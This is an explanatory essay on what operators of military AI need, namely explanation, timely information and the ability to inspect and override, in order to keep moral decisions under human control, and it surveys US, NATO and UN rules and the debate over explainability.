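# What Operators of Military AI Need to Stay in Control of Moral Decisions

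## Military AI, its operators and the idea of human control

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort sensor data, classify ships and aircraft as friendly or hostile, propose targets, draft plans and, in some weapons, fire. The operator is the person who uses or supervises such a system during an operation, as distinct from the engineers who designed it and the commander who ordered its use. Since about 2013, diplomats, lawyers, engineers and campaigners have argued over how much the operator must know and be able to do for a system to count as under human control. Policy makers and designers commonly ask that the operator get an explanation of what the system proposes, receive information in time to use it, and be able to inspect and override the system's plans. It is less clear whether an operator who has all three makes the moral decisions or only approves them.

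*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), a chapter from the Dutch research organisation TNO, gives three practical reasons for the push towards automation. Radio links to a remotely piloted machine may fail, or an enemy may jam them. Some attacks, by hypersonic missile or over computer networks, unfold too fast for a person to control the defence manually. And a swarm of robots would need too many pilots. Institutions are also forming around the technology. The Pentagon has set near-term deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

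### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The Goalkeeper, a naval gun system, has such a mode, which navies use in open water against fast incoming missiles. A decision-support system only offers an assessment, a target or a plan, which a person may accept, change or reject. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) argues that the crucial difference between the two is the role that the design gives to the human operator.

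The line between carrying out a human decision and making a new one is less clear than the definitions suggest. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, even as the Pentagon pushes to put AI into its weapons. Van Diggelen and colleagues show why with naval examples. A guided torpedo carries out a decision its crew made at launch, and few people would say it decides anything when it hits. An intelligent mine that explodes when it recognises a certain ship's acoustic signature has a looser instruction, and an unmanned vessel ordered to neutralise any contact it classifies as a threat has a much looser one. Somewhere along this range the machine stops carrying out a human decision and starts making its own, and van Diggelen and colleagues think only expert judgement, case by case,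 can determine where.

Public debate has mostly concerned autonomous weapons, because a decision-support system formally leaves the operator in charge. Reports from Gaza cast doubt on how much control the operator has in practice. Citing investigations that the magazines +972 and Local Call published in 2023 and 2024, Amoroso and colleagues describe systems that the Israeli military allegedly used to draw up lists of bombing targets for human reviewers to approve or reject. Anonymous sources said that output had risen from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and that superiors judged the reviewers by how many targets they produced. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target marked by a system called Lavender, long enough to check that the person was male. The numbers need some caution because they come from unnamed people speaking to journalists. But the problem these sources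 describe is plausible and can arise without autonomous weapons, since humans approved every strike but may have given the approvals very little thought.

People who want more military AI are also interested in decision support. *The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military* argues that the fixation on lethal autonomous weapons has harmed the ethical debate, which should cover both the opportunities and the risks of AI at every step of military decision-making.

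### In, on and out of the loop

People often describe the operator's position in relation to a control loop, the engineering term for the repeating cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. A person *in the loop* has to approve an attack before it goes ahead. A person *on the loop* watches the system run and can step in when necessary, which engineers call supervisory control. When the person is *out of the loop*, the system selects and attacks targets with nobody approving or supervising it at the time. Decision-support systems put the operator in the loop by design, while autonomous weapons may have someone on the loop or nobody at all.

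In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, Boardman and McNeish grant that the "loop" picture of human control is clear but think it oversimplifies. Real-time supervision is sometimes impossible because communications are down, the response must be faster than a person can manage, there are too many machines to watch, or there is more information than a person can process. Commanders can still exercise control by deciding beforehand where, when and how a system may operate, but the loop picture has no obvious place for that.

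Being in the loop does not guarantee a person any power. Government experts at the United Nations have begun to talk of "nominal human control", which Boardman and McNeish explain as the risk that a person is there mainly to satisfy a policy requirement and has little or no real agency. Such a person can still take the blame. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that unexpectedly returns control to its driver in difficult motorway traffic. The driver is formally in control when the car crashes but never had the time or awareness to prevent it.

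### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase grew out of a dispute over British policy. In 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence published a doctrine note on unmanned systems. It described an unmanned aircraft that finds targets and reports them to a supervisor, and said it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data. It added that this would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system could properly assess the principles of the law of war. Meanwhile, ministers were assuring Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control.

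Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) set the two positions side by side. Article 36 is a British group that campaigns against harm from weapons, and it released the paper on the day it hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, as Article 36's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013) records. The paper's main point was that a promise of "human control" rules out almost nothing. Somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so even a fully autonomous weapon is under human control in that thin sense. The group therefore asked for *meaningful* human control over *individual attacks*, and gave three requirements:

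- The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason why the system suggested an object as a target, the aims of the mission, and the immediate and longer-term effects of the weapon.
- A human operator must start the attack by a positive action.
- The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows.

The words "individual attacks" matter as much as "meaningful". Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several objects, but argued that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need timely thought about target, context and effects. In a later briefing for members of Parliament, Article 36 (2015) said that control must, at a minimum, involve more than a person pressing a button on a computer's instruction.

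*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credits Article 36 with coining the phrase "meaningful human control". The phrase spread quickly, and when government experts met in Geneva in May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, many states welcomed it as a basis for discussion. Speakers often left out the words "over individual attacks", so one might mean control over a weapon system and another control over its targeting functions. They also differed on what counted as control. Some meant that an operator monitors the system and makes every critical decision. Others thought that reliable and predictable design could be enough, without anyone approving each attack. UNIDIR was not troubled by this ambiguity, and pointed out that treaties on the law of war contain terms such as "unnecessary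 suffering" without defining them. That is a fair point about diplomacy, but an undefined term gives little help to the people who design an operator's screen or have to use it.

Thirteen years after the first paper, "meaningful human control" is still a demand. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the parties to the same convention failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty, with the United States and Russia among those opposed. Their experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. Days before the meeting, the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) had urged governments to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

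A NATO research group, HFM-330, took a more practical route and wrote a working description to give its own research a common footing. As Boardman and McNeish report it, people have control when they can make "informed choices in sufficient time to influence AI-based systems", either to bring about an effect they want or to prevent one they do not want, now or later. It applies to any military AI, weapon or not. Each part of it can also fail while the others hold. An officer may have an hour and know nothing useful, or know everything and have four seconds, or have both time and knowledge and no means of changing what the machine does. (An earlier NATO team had divided the same ground into six dimensions, among them freedom of choice and understanding of the system.)

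Influence over a system is a weak standard, though. Somebody who can abort a strike influences the system, even if the machine found the target, weighed the lives at stake and picked the moment. Van Diggelen and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which people must be enabled to make *all* the moral decisions and machines must make none. A machine may still carry out a moral decision that people made beforehand, so the standard allows both prior control, exercised before the problem arises, and real-time control, exercised when it does. Most of the later disagreements start from the difference between influencing a system and making the moral decision oneself.

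### Moral decisions and two rules of war

Van Diggelen and colleagues define a moral decision as one that affects human values. Physical integrity is the obvious value in war, but they also include privacy, freedom, safety and equality. A decision may affect these values directly or through later decisions in the chain, and the values may be the decision maker's own or someone else's. Choosing not to act is also a moral decision under this definition, as is passing the decision to another person.

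Moral decisions include far more than pulling a trigger. Software that labels an approaching contact "hostile" harms nobody itself, but the label may lead someone to open fire. Sending an unarmed robot to search a house for signs of terrorism involves weighing the residents' privacy against the neighbours' safety. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite earlier work that divides the path to an attack into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war, through strategy and target selection, to the strike. Others have likened these stages to an iceberg, because only the last few are visible. People make moral decisions at every stage, using the information available at that level and time, and no single person makes *the* moral decision. The operator becomes involved late, after others have already decided a good deal.

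The definition is very wide. Almost anything an army does affects someone's safety, so we can't tell from the definition alone which decisions deserve a person's full attention. For attacks, two rules in the law of war narrow them down.

The rule of distinction allows soldiers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects, but it does not forbid every attack that will kill civilians. Pavlischek (2010), a retired US Marine colonel, explains that soldiers need not spare a legitimate target merely because destroying it may unintentionally injure noncombatants or damage their property. Foreseen but unintended civilian deaths fall under proportionality, the rule that expected civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage.

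Proportionality requires weighing civilian deaths against military advantage, but there is no common unit for the two. The political theorist Michael Walzer remarks that if a factory matters to the enemy's war effort, almost any number of deaths could plausibly pass as "not disproportionate" to its destruction. Article 36 made a similar point against the British doctrine note, which had treated the two rules as problems that are hard for a machine to solve. The group argued that there is no way to explain where the point at which harm becomes excessive lies, and that finding it takes a moral judgement. Joanna Wilson, on the law blog of the ICRC, quotes the scholar Kalmanovitz, who similarly argues that both rules rest on what is reasonable and that this makes human judgement indispensable. Software might still produce sensible estimates of harm, but even a good estimate doesn't settle how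 much harm is excessive.

### The apartment building

A US colonel who fought in Afghanistan described a typical situation, which van Diggelen and colleagues retell. Taliban fighters are on the roof of a small apartment building, firing at American soldiers. The soldiers do not know who else is inside. There may be a family or several families, civilians whom the Taliban are holding there, people who came in to find shelter from the war, or nobody. The soldiers see three options:

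- They can destroy the building with artillery or an air strike. This is the safest course for them and removes the fighters, and it may kill everyone inside.
- They can approach or enter the building and aim directly at the fighters. This spares the civilians much of the danger and moves it onto the soldiers.
- They can withdraw. Nobody in the building dies by their hand, and the enemy keeps the ground.

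Distinction and proportionality do not settle whether the soldiers should shell the building. Distinction allows them to aim at the men on the roof and forbids them to aim at a family on the second floor, but shelling the building to kill the fighters does not count as aiming at the family. Proportionality then requires them to weigh a harm they cannot count, since the shells may kill no civilians if the building is otherwise empty, or a dozen or more if three families are inside. Even though the fighters chose to shelter there, the soldiers must still take constant care to minimise harm to civilians. Human Rights Watch pointed out that this duty holds when the other side uses civilians as shields, in its account of a fight that resembles the colonel's. In 2007 Taliban fighters occupied a village in Kandahar province, would not let the residents leave and spent days preparing firing positions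 in the houses. US air strikes and tank fire then killed four civilians.

Thoughtful people who know the rules still disagree about what to do. The philosopher Jeff McMahan quotes Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer, who hold that soldiers under fire from a rooftop should not call for artillery or air strikes but should try to get close enough to find out who is inside, or to aim at the fighters. McMahan notes that others put the soldiers' lives first, often to defend artillery or air attacks in such circumstances. The colonel thought that withdrawal is sometimes right when getting closer is impossible or too risky. The dispute is about how much risk soldiers are obliged to take for the sake of strangers, and sensors cannot measure that.

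Now suppose that the officer in charge has a decision-support system. The colonel mentioned no such system, and this invented one does not represent a real product. The system combines drone video, heat readings and intercepted phone signals, estimates that the building probably holds no civilians, ranks the three options and recommends artillery. The fighters are still shooting as the officer, who is the operator here, decides whether to accept, change or reject the recommendation.

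If the officer accepts, they have been in the loop and have taken the positive action that Article 36 asked for. If the information was good and there was time to take it in, the choice may well satisfy NATO's working description too. But it is still open to doubt who decided that the chance of killing a family was worth taking. Perhaps the officer thought about the people who might be in the building and judged the risk acceptable. Or perhaps the officer agreed with a ranking in which a designer had set the weight of a civilian life months before, with no particular building in mind. Both cases would look the same to an observer. What does the operator need for the choice to be their own moral decision?

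## The three capabilities and the rules that ask for them

The usual answer is that operators need an explanation, timely information, and the ability to inspect and override the plan. People use all three terms loosely, and a feature labelled "explanation" or "override" can barely help the operator. It therefore matters what each term means and which failure each capability should prevent.

### What each capability is

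An explanation shows the operator, in terms they can follow, why the system produced a particular output, including which data it used, what it inferred from them and how certain the inference is. It should keep the operator from accepting a recommendation on trust. For example, the system might rate the building as probably empty because it picked up no phone signals. An officer who learns this may recall that families in the district switch off their phones during fighting, and so discount the estimate. The officer could not catch the mistake if the system showed only "civilians unlikely". Explanations should also keep operators from rejecting a sound recommendation because it looks odd.

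Information about the situation and the state of the system is timely if it reaches the operator while it can still change the outcome. The operator needs enough time to understand it, decide, and act. Suppose a report that someone has seen children at a window arrives 20 seconds before the guns will fire. If the officer needs 12 seconds to read and understand the report, and an order to hold fire takes five seconds to reach the guns, three seconds remain for the decision. Timely information is meant to keep the operator from being like a driver who gets the steering wheel back in the middle of heavy traffic, with too little time to react.

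Operators need to be able to inspect and override a plan so that a machine doesn't carry out something that a person on the spot knows to be wrong. Inspecting means seeing the system's planned actions before it carries them out, in enough detail to notice an objectionable step. Overriding means changing or stopping the plan and having the system comply. Some overrides only abort. Others let the operator reject a plan and ask for another, edit it (a later time, a smaller weapon), or replace it with a plan of their own. Operators need both abilities because they have to see the plan to know when to abort it, and they can't prevent a wrong they notice unless they can change or stop the plan.

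The capabilities also trade off against each other. A fuller explanation takes longer to read, and the information behind a plan gets older while the operator inspects it.

### Observability, predictability and directability

Engineers who design teams of people and machines use three similar requirements. Matthew Johnson and Alonso Vera, in *No AI Is an Island* (2019), take them from earlier work on such teams and argue that a machine must be able to work with others as well as do its own task. Observability means that each member shows the others the relevant parts of its status and of what it knows about the team, the task and the surroundings. Predictability means that each member acts regularly enough for others to rely on its actions when planning their own. Directability means that members can direct one another's behaviour and accept direction.

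Timely information and inspection are both forms of observability, and an override is a form of directability, but the categories don't match exactly. A machine may be fully observable without explaining anything. For example, a display can show that the system has switched from "unknown" to "hostile" without giving a reason. None of the three capabilities guarantees predictability either. An operator who inspects a plan can see the next steps, but also needs some idea of what the system will do if a door opens and a child walks out.

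The engineering requirements are mutual, so the machine should also be able to observe and predict the person. But they are requirements for coordination, and a team can coordinate perfectly in doing something it should not do. A machine can be easy to observe, predict and direct even if no one has thought about the civilians it might harm.

### NATO's six dimensions

A NATO exploratory team started from the human's position and described control along six dimensions, which Boardman and McNeish briefly define. Each dimension is a matter of degree and can rise or fall during an operation.

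| Dimension | What it measures | What the three capabilities contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | How far the user can choose from all the possible courses of action | Little, unless the override lets the operator substitute a plan of their own |
| Ability to affect the system | Whether the user can change its behaviour, in real time or by setting bounds in advance | Override covers real time; setting bounds in advance falls outside the trio |
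| Time | Whether the user can process information, decide and act | Timely information, if the deadline leaves room for thought |
| Understanding of the situation | Whether the user's picture is accurate enough for an informed choice | Timely information |
| Understanding of the system | Whether the user knows its state, where its information comes from, how good that is, and the reasons for its recommendations | Explanation |
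| Ability to predict | Whether the user can foresee how the system will behave in different circumstances | Inspection covers the current plan only |

The three capabilities support the two kinds of understanding well, because explanation and timely information are both ways of informing people. They do least for freedom of choice. The officer at the apartment building may accept, change or reject a ranking of three options. A fourth might be to keep the fighters pinned down while somebody finds a neighbour who knows who lives there. If the system did not generate that option, neither a perfect explanation of the ranking nor an inspection of the artillery plan will reveal it.

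An officer can still think of an option the system left out. An override that lets the officer write a new plan restores much of the freedom to choose that option, at least on paper. But the officer then has to devise the plan under fire, when the system has already offered a finished one. Freedom of choice also depends on things no interface controls. The reviewers in Gaza could formally reject any target, but their superiors were allegedly pressing them to produce more. Orders and rules of engagement also narrow an officer's choices, often for good reason, so complete freedom can't be the aim. The dimension is still useful because it makes a designer or commander ask who removed the other options, and when.

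### What the American and NATO texts require

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, sets the most specific requirements for an operator's screen. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have described "appropriate" as a flexible standard that need not mean manual control of the weapon. Under the 2023 edition, the interface between people and machines must be readily understandable to trained operators, give them feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. If a weapon cannot complete its engagement within the time and area that its commander and operator intended, it must stop or obtain further input from the operator.

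These rules resemble the three capabilities but are weaker. An operator can understand an interface without understanding the reasoning behind it. Feedback on system status shows what the machine is doing, but not what is happening around the target. A deactivation procedure lets the operator abort, but does not guarantee that the operator can review a plan beforehand or edit it.

NATO adopted six principles of responsible use with its AI strategy in 2021. Under the principle of explainability and traceability, applications should be "appropriately understandable and transparent". Under the principle of governability, they should allow for suitable interaction between people and machines, and for the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The other four principles concern lawfulness, responsibility, reliability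 and bias. The principles do not include freedom of choice, the first item on the exploratory team's list.

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and about fifty states have endorsed it. Much of it follows the NATO language, including the clause on disengaging or deactivating systems. It adds that people who use military AI or approve its use should have enough training to understand its capabilities and limits, judge its use in context, and reduce automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It also calls for methods, data sources and documentation that defence personnel can examine and audit. This may help auditors more than operators, who are unlikely to consult design documents during an attack.

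### The UN text and its changing words

Governments have also been drafting an international text in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, provides for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" but does not use the word "meaningful". Campaigners have noticed the omission, and the September 2026 programme on the website of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) includes a side event about "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

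Under the December draft, states should provide understandable interfaces and training, and take measures against automation bias. They should ensure that people in the chain of command anticipate and control a weapon's effects by limiting its targets, duration, area and number of engagements. They should also ensure that the weapon can be deactivated in time "and/or" can destroy or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a weapon that shuts itself down after an hour could satisfy the measure even if no operator could stop it earlier.

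By July 2026 the draft had moved closer to the language of explanation. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed its requirements that the operation of such weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and called the requirements on testing and reliability essential to making human control meaningful. It also asked for firmer limits, above all a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the paragraph on human control and judgement, whose components included:

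- a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess legal compliance and ethical considerations;
- operational restrictions on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements;
- an assurance that only a human can change the system's target and mission parameters;
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

Most of these are forms of control exercised before the attack, and only deactivation clearly gives an operator something to do during it. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* describes an earlier consultation at which the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put the underlying question to delegations. He asked whether the law of war always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages its target, or whether people can exercise control more indirectly, for instance beforehand.

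The chair loosened the text a little more in the final week. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he introduced a new version on 3 September. He had amended one paragraph because "an understanding is difficult to ensure", so that states would instead ensure that the matter *can* be understood. The change is reasonable, since nobody can guarantee that an operator understands something. But it moves the duty from the operator's understanding to the designer's product, so the duty could be met even if no operator understood the matter.

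The wording also changed from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". According to another United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original but accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. On the last day, Türkiye gave a narrower reading, according to the United Nations transcript of that meeting. It said that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, and that a weapon may still act autonomously within mission parameters that a human has authorised.

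The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, quotes the definition states agreed on: a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by a human operating it. Before the adoption, the chair clarified how the definition applies when people choose a group of targets and the weapon picks among them. If the personnel identified the group themselves, such as one particular formation, they have determined the targets. If they only named a category and the system finds the objects that belong to it, the system falls under the definition. The unmanned vessel with orders to neutralise any contact it classifies as a threat is an autonomous weapon by that test, and a torpedo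 that the crew fired at a particular ship is not.

The table compares the wording on operators. For the UN group it combines the drafts of December 2025 and July 2026.

| Text | Explanation | Timely information | Inspection and override | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Interface that trained operators readily understand | Feedback on system status | Procedures to activate and deactivate functions | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
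| NATO principles (2021) | Applications "appropriately understandable" | Ability to detect unintended consequences | Disengaging or deactivating | All military AI |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Training in capabilities and limits; auditable documentation | Ability to detect unintended consequences | Disengaging or deactivating | All military AI |
| UN expert group | Understandable interfaces; explainable operation | No separate provision for operators | Deactivation; only humans change mission parameters | Lethal autonomous weapons |

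All four provide for some way to switch the machine off. None of these provisions specifies how much time an operator must get to think, or entitles the operator to see a plan before the machine carries it out.

### What the November conference decided

The group's report went to the convention's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. On the opening day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that both countries looked set to resist negotiations on binding rules. Every decision needed consensus, and the talks ran past their Friday deadline into the early hours of Saturday. The 128 parties agreed to launch, in the words of the conference president, Julien Thoni, "the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years, according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026),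 an AFP report in The New Indian Express. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "elaborate".

AFP's explanation for the resistance from the United States and Russia is that countries which have the technology are reluctant to accept limits on its use. That is plausible, but neither delegation gave this reason. In September both had spoken warmly of the draft. The American delegate thought it was a robust enough basis for further discussion, but wanted it to state existing law correctly and clearly mark whatever was not law, since the states in the room belonged to different treaties. France and Portugal, which supported the draft, reminded colleagues that it was not a treaty. Türkiye went further and said that the work should neither lead to a binding instrument nor serve as the basis for one. States may therefore have been able to agree on the wording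 partly because it did not bind them.

### Binding rules, voluntary promises and decision support

The law of war already binds states and soldiers, whatever tools they use, so an officer who orders artillery fire on a software recommendation has the same duties of distinction and proportionality as one who used a paper map. Many states must also review new weapons for legality under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Neither the United States nor Türkiye is a party to that protocol, although the American directive also requires legal reviews. The treaties do not mention explanations, interfaces or overrides.

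Directive 3000.09 binds the Pentagon's staff and, through contracts, the companies that build its weapons. It is an internal policy, so the department can rewrite it. The deputy secretary can also waive its senior-level review of certain autonomous weapons when there is an urgent military need. NATO's principles and the Political Declaration are promises without legal force. The UN group's elements are currently a text that states have agreed to discuss further.

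The rules are also vaguer for decision support than for weapons. The directive and the UN text were written for weapons, while NATO's principles and the Political Declaration cover both in general terms. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) notes that a new UN forum now deals with military uses of AI more broadly. By comparison, the European Union's AI Act has a detailed article on human oversight of high-risk civilian systems, which requires that overseers be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The Act exempts systems that are exclusively for military use.

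The UN definition might indirectly cover some decision-support software. Sari points out that earlier drafts covered only components "functionally integrated" with a weapon, which would have excluded a weather station whose data a missile battery can operate without. The adopted wording covers components "operating together", and the test is what they can do in combination. In a network where one program finds a target, another confirms it and a weapon fires, the first program could count as part of an autonomous weapon and need a legal review. Sari is unsure whether states intended this.

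Even that reading would probably not cover the officer's system at the apartment building, because the system only ranks options and a gun crew fires on a human order. The officer must follow the law of war and may work for a government that has promised understandable AI. But neither the American interface rules nor the UN text clearly entitles the officer to learn why the system classifies the building as empty.

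## Explanation: what it tells the operator and what it leaves out

An officer who asks why the system classifies the apartment building as empty could get several kinds of answer. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) describes three: a statement of confidence, a feature attribution and a contrastive explanation. Each answers a different question, so an operator who gets only one may still lack information that another would have provided.

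### Three kinds of explanation

A confidence explanation indicates how far the operator can rely on an output. Suppose the system reports that it found no civilians in 100 earlier buildings with similar readings, and that it was right about 85 of them. (All figures for the apartment building are invented.) The officer can infer a roughly 15% chance that somebody is inside, provided this building resembles the earlier ones. The system could let the officer look through those cases to see whether they came from the same kind of district, but van der Waa and colleagues point out that this takes time and mental effort. The count alone is quick to read but doesn't show how similar the earlier buildings were. It also requires somebody to have found out afterwards who was in the 100 buildings, which is hard to do once a building has been shelled.

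A feature attribution shows how strongly each observation counted for or against the system's output. In the officer's case, it might be a bar chart in which the lack of phone signals counts most towards "no civilians", low heat readings count somewhat less, and washing on a balcony counts slightly against. The officer can read this at a glance and discount any evidence that local knowledge undermines, such as the lack of phone signals. But the chart does not show why the system gives that evidence so much weight. It also includes only what the sensors recorded, so it would leave out a family in a cellar that the heat sensor cannot reach.

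A contrastive explanation tells the operator why the system chose one option over another. Suppose the officer asks why artillery ranks above approaching the building, and the system ranks options by the deaths it expects. If civilians are inside, shelling would kill six of them on average, so a 15% chance that they are there gives 0.9 expected civilian deaths. Approaching would cost one soldier's life and 0.1 civilian lives on average. If every death counts the same, artillery scores 0.9 and approaching scores 1.1, so artillery ranks higher. Now let *w* be the weight of a civilian death relative to a soldier's. The two options tie when

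0.9*w* = 1 + 0.1*w*, so *w* = 1.25.

Artillery therefore ranks first only because the designers gave a civilian death less than 1.25 times the weight of a soldier's. The operator could not have learned this from the confidence figure or the bar chart.

Contrastive explanations are difficult to give because the system must identify which alternative the operator has in mind. If the officer had asked why the system did not recommend withdrawing, the answer would have depended on how much someone valued the ground. According to van der Waa and colleagues, systems cannot yet reliably infer the intended comparison from a plain "why?" in a complex moral task. Contrastive explanations work if there are only two options, if the comparison is always the same, or if the operator has time to name it.

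*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper from the defence company HENSOLDT and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, sketches how some of this could work on a submarine. The software cannot determine whether an approaching vessel is civilian or military. Its highest score is 28% for a training ship, which the white paper treats as a rather civilian class, followed by 20% for a military patrol boat. A heatmap over the picture marks the bow as the part that raised the military score. The officer zooms in, recognises a whaling harpoon and orders the submarine to dive out of the fishing boat's way. This is a design sketch with a hand-picked picture rather than a test with users. The explanation is useful here because the officer can check it by looking at the harpoon, whereas the officer at the apartment building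 cannot see inside to check.

### "The AI said so"

There is also a moral argument for explanations that applies whether or not they reduce errors. Brand and Nannini (2023) argue in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* that people exercise their agency when they know the reasons for an action and adopt them as their own. A bank employee who grants a loan because the applicant earns enough to repay it acts for a reason. If the employee grants it because an opaque program recommended it, the only reason is that "the AI said so", and the employee has become an instrument of the program. An explanation gives the employee reasons they can endorse or reject.

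Brand and Nannini base this on the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's account of duty, in which moral duties hold between people who could change places and can give each other reasons. A machine cannot change places with a loan applicant or a family on the second floor, so somebody who can must have reasons to give them.

A well-tested system's record gives an officer a reason to believe its output, just as a doctor can trust a blood test without knowing the chemistry. If the system is right in 85 cases out of 100, the officer has good reason to think that the building is probably empty. But the record doesn't justify accepting the 15% risk that the system is wrong, and the officer would have to answer for taking that risk. The argument for explanations therefore seems strongest when the output recommends an action, because a recommendation already contains a choice about whose lives to risk.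 Brand and Nannini also accept that explanations can only give an officer reasons for acting if they truthfully represent how the system reached its output, which researchers still dispute for many current methods.

### Wood's objection

Nathan Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks people debating military AI expect too much of explanations. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) starts with the many autonomous weapons that contain no AI. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar emissions, and a gun that defends a ship against missiles relies mainly on a target's speed and heading. The crew need to know when such a weapon will work and when it won't, and training can teach them that. Wood is right about this, so requiring all weapons to be explainable would often fail to address what crews need to know. But the argument has little bearing on decision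 support, where a person has to judge each output.

Wood argues that when current military systems do use AI, it is often simple enough to be transparent. Opaque AI may still be harmless in some uses, such as a program that flies dogfights against other jets and is unlikely to mistake its target. But in the submarine sketch, even sorting ships into civilian and military requires a deep neural network. And a simple program is transparent only to people who can see how it works. The ranking of artillery above approaching comes from simple addition, but the officer will not learn how much weight a civilian death was given unless a designer puts it on the screen.

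Wood's main argument is about AI that really is opaque. Explanations help engineers train such a system and find out why it went wrong, but do much less for the soldiers who use it. When nobody supervises a weapon, nobody reads its explanations while it operates, and a list drawn up beforehand of everything that might matter would be too long to use. When somebody supervises it, a short explanation leaves out subtle factors, and a full one takes too long to read and may require an engineer's training. Explanations can also be uninformative. Wood cites an example from computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who compared two heatmaps of the same picture of a dog. One showed the evidence that the animal was a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it was a transverse flute, and they looked almost the same.

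On this view, soldiers need to be able to predict the system, which they learn to do by training with it for a long time, as a handler does with a dog. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his family dog, Buddy, including one that means he knows there is food nearby and is trying to find it before anyone stops him, and another that means he wants to roll in something disgusting. An animal psychologist may have a better theory of dogs and still be worse than Wood at predicting Buddy.

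The comparison with dogs fits machines that take actions more closely than machines that give advice. Handlers learn because they see at once what the dog did, whereas an officer who relies on estimates of who is in a building may never find out whether the estimates were right. Being able to predict the system is also not enough for a moral decision. An officer could know for certain that the system recommends artillery whenever it puts the chance that civilians are present below 20%, and still not know whether to follow the recommendation. Wood also draws too sharp a contrast between predicting and explaining, since van der Waa and colleagues cite studies in which attributions and contrastive explanations made systems easier to predict.

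Wood's historical example is ambiguous too. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Wood blames poor teamwork between people and machines, including overconfidence in the ship's Aegis combat system, and thinks explainability was irrelevant. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives nearly the opposite account, in which Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. If so, showing the crew why Aegis identified the plane as civilian might have helped, provided they had time to read the explanation.

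Wood's warning that explanations can create false assurance is more convincing. Commanders may treat explainability as a formality and hand the system to people who barely know it, and soldiers may trust it more than they should. There is now some experimental evidence on this last risk.

### What explanations do to reliance

Ideally, explanations would make people follow advice more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found only the first effect. In the study, 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right three quarters of the time. Half of them also got written explanations. Those who got explanations followed 74.6% of the correct advice, compared with 69.9% for those who didn't. They overrode 37.7% of the wrong advice, compared with 40.0%, a difference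 that could easily be due to chance.

Participants with explanations still made about three percentage points more correct decisions. Most of the advice was right, so anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their average accuracy, even if they are no better at spotting errors. No group got more than 67% of the answers right, and anyone who had always followed the AI would have got 75%.

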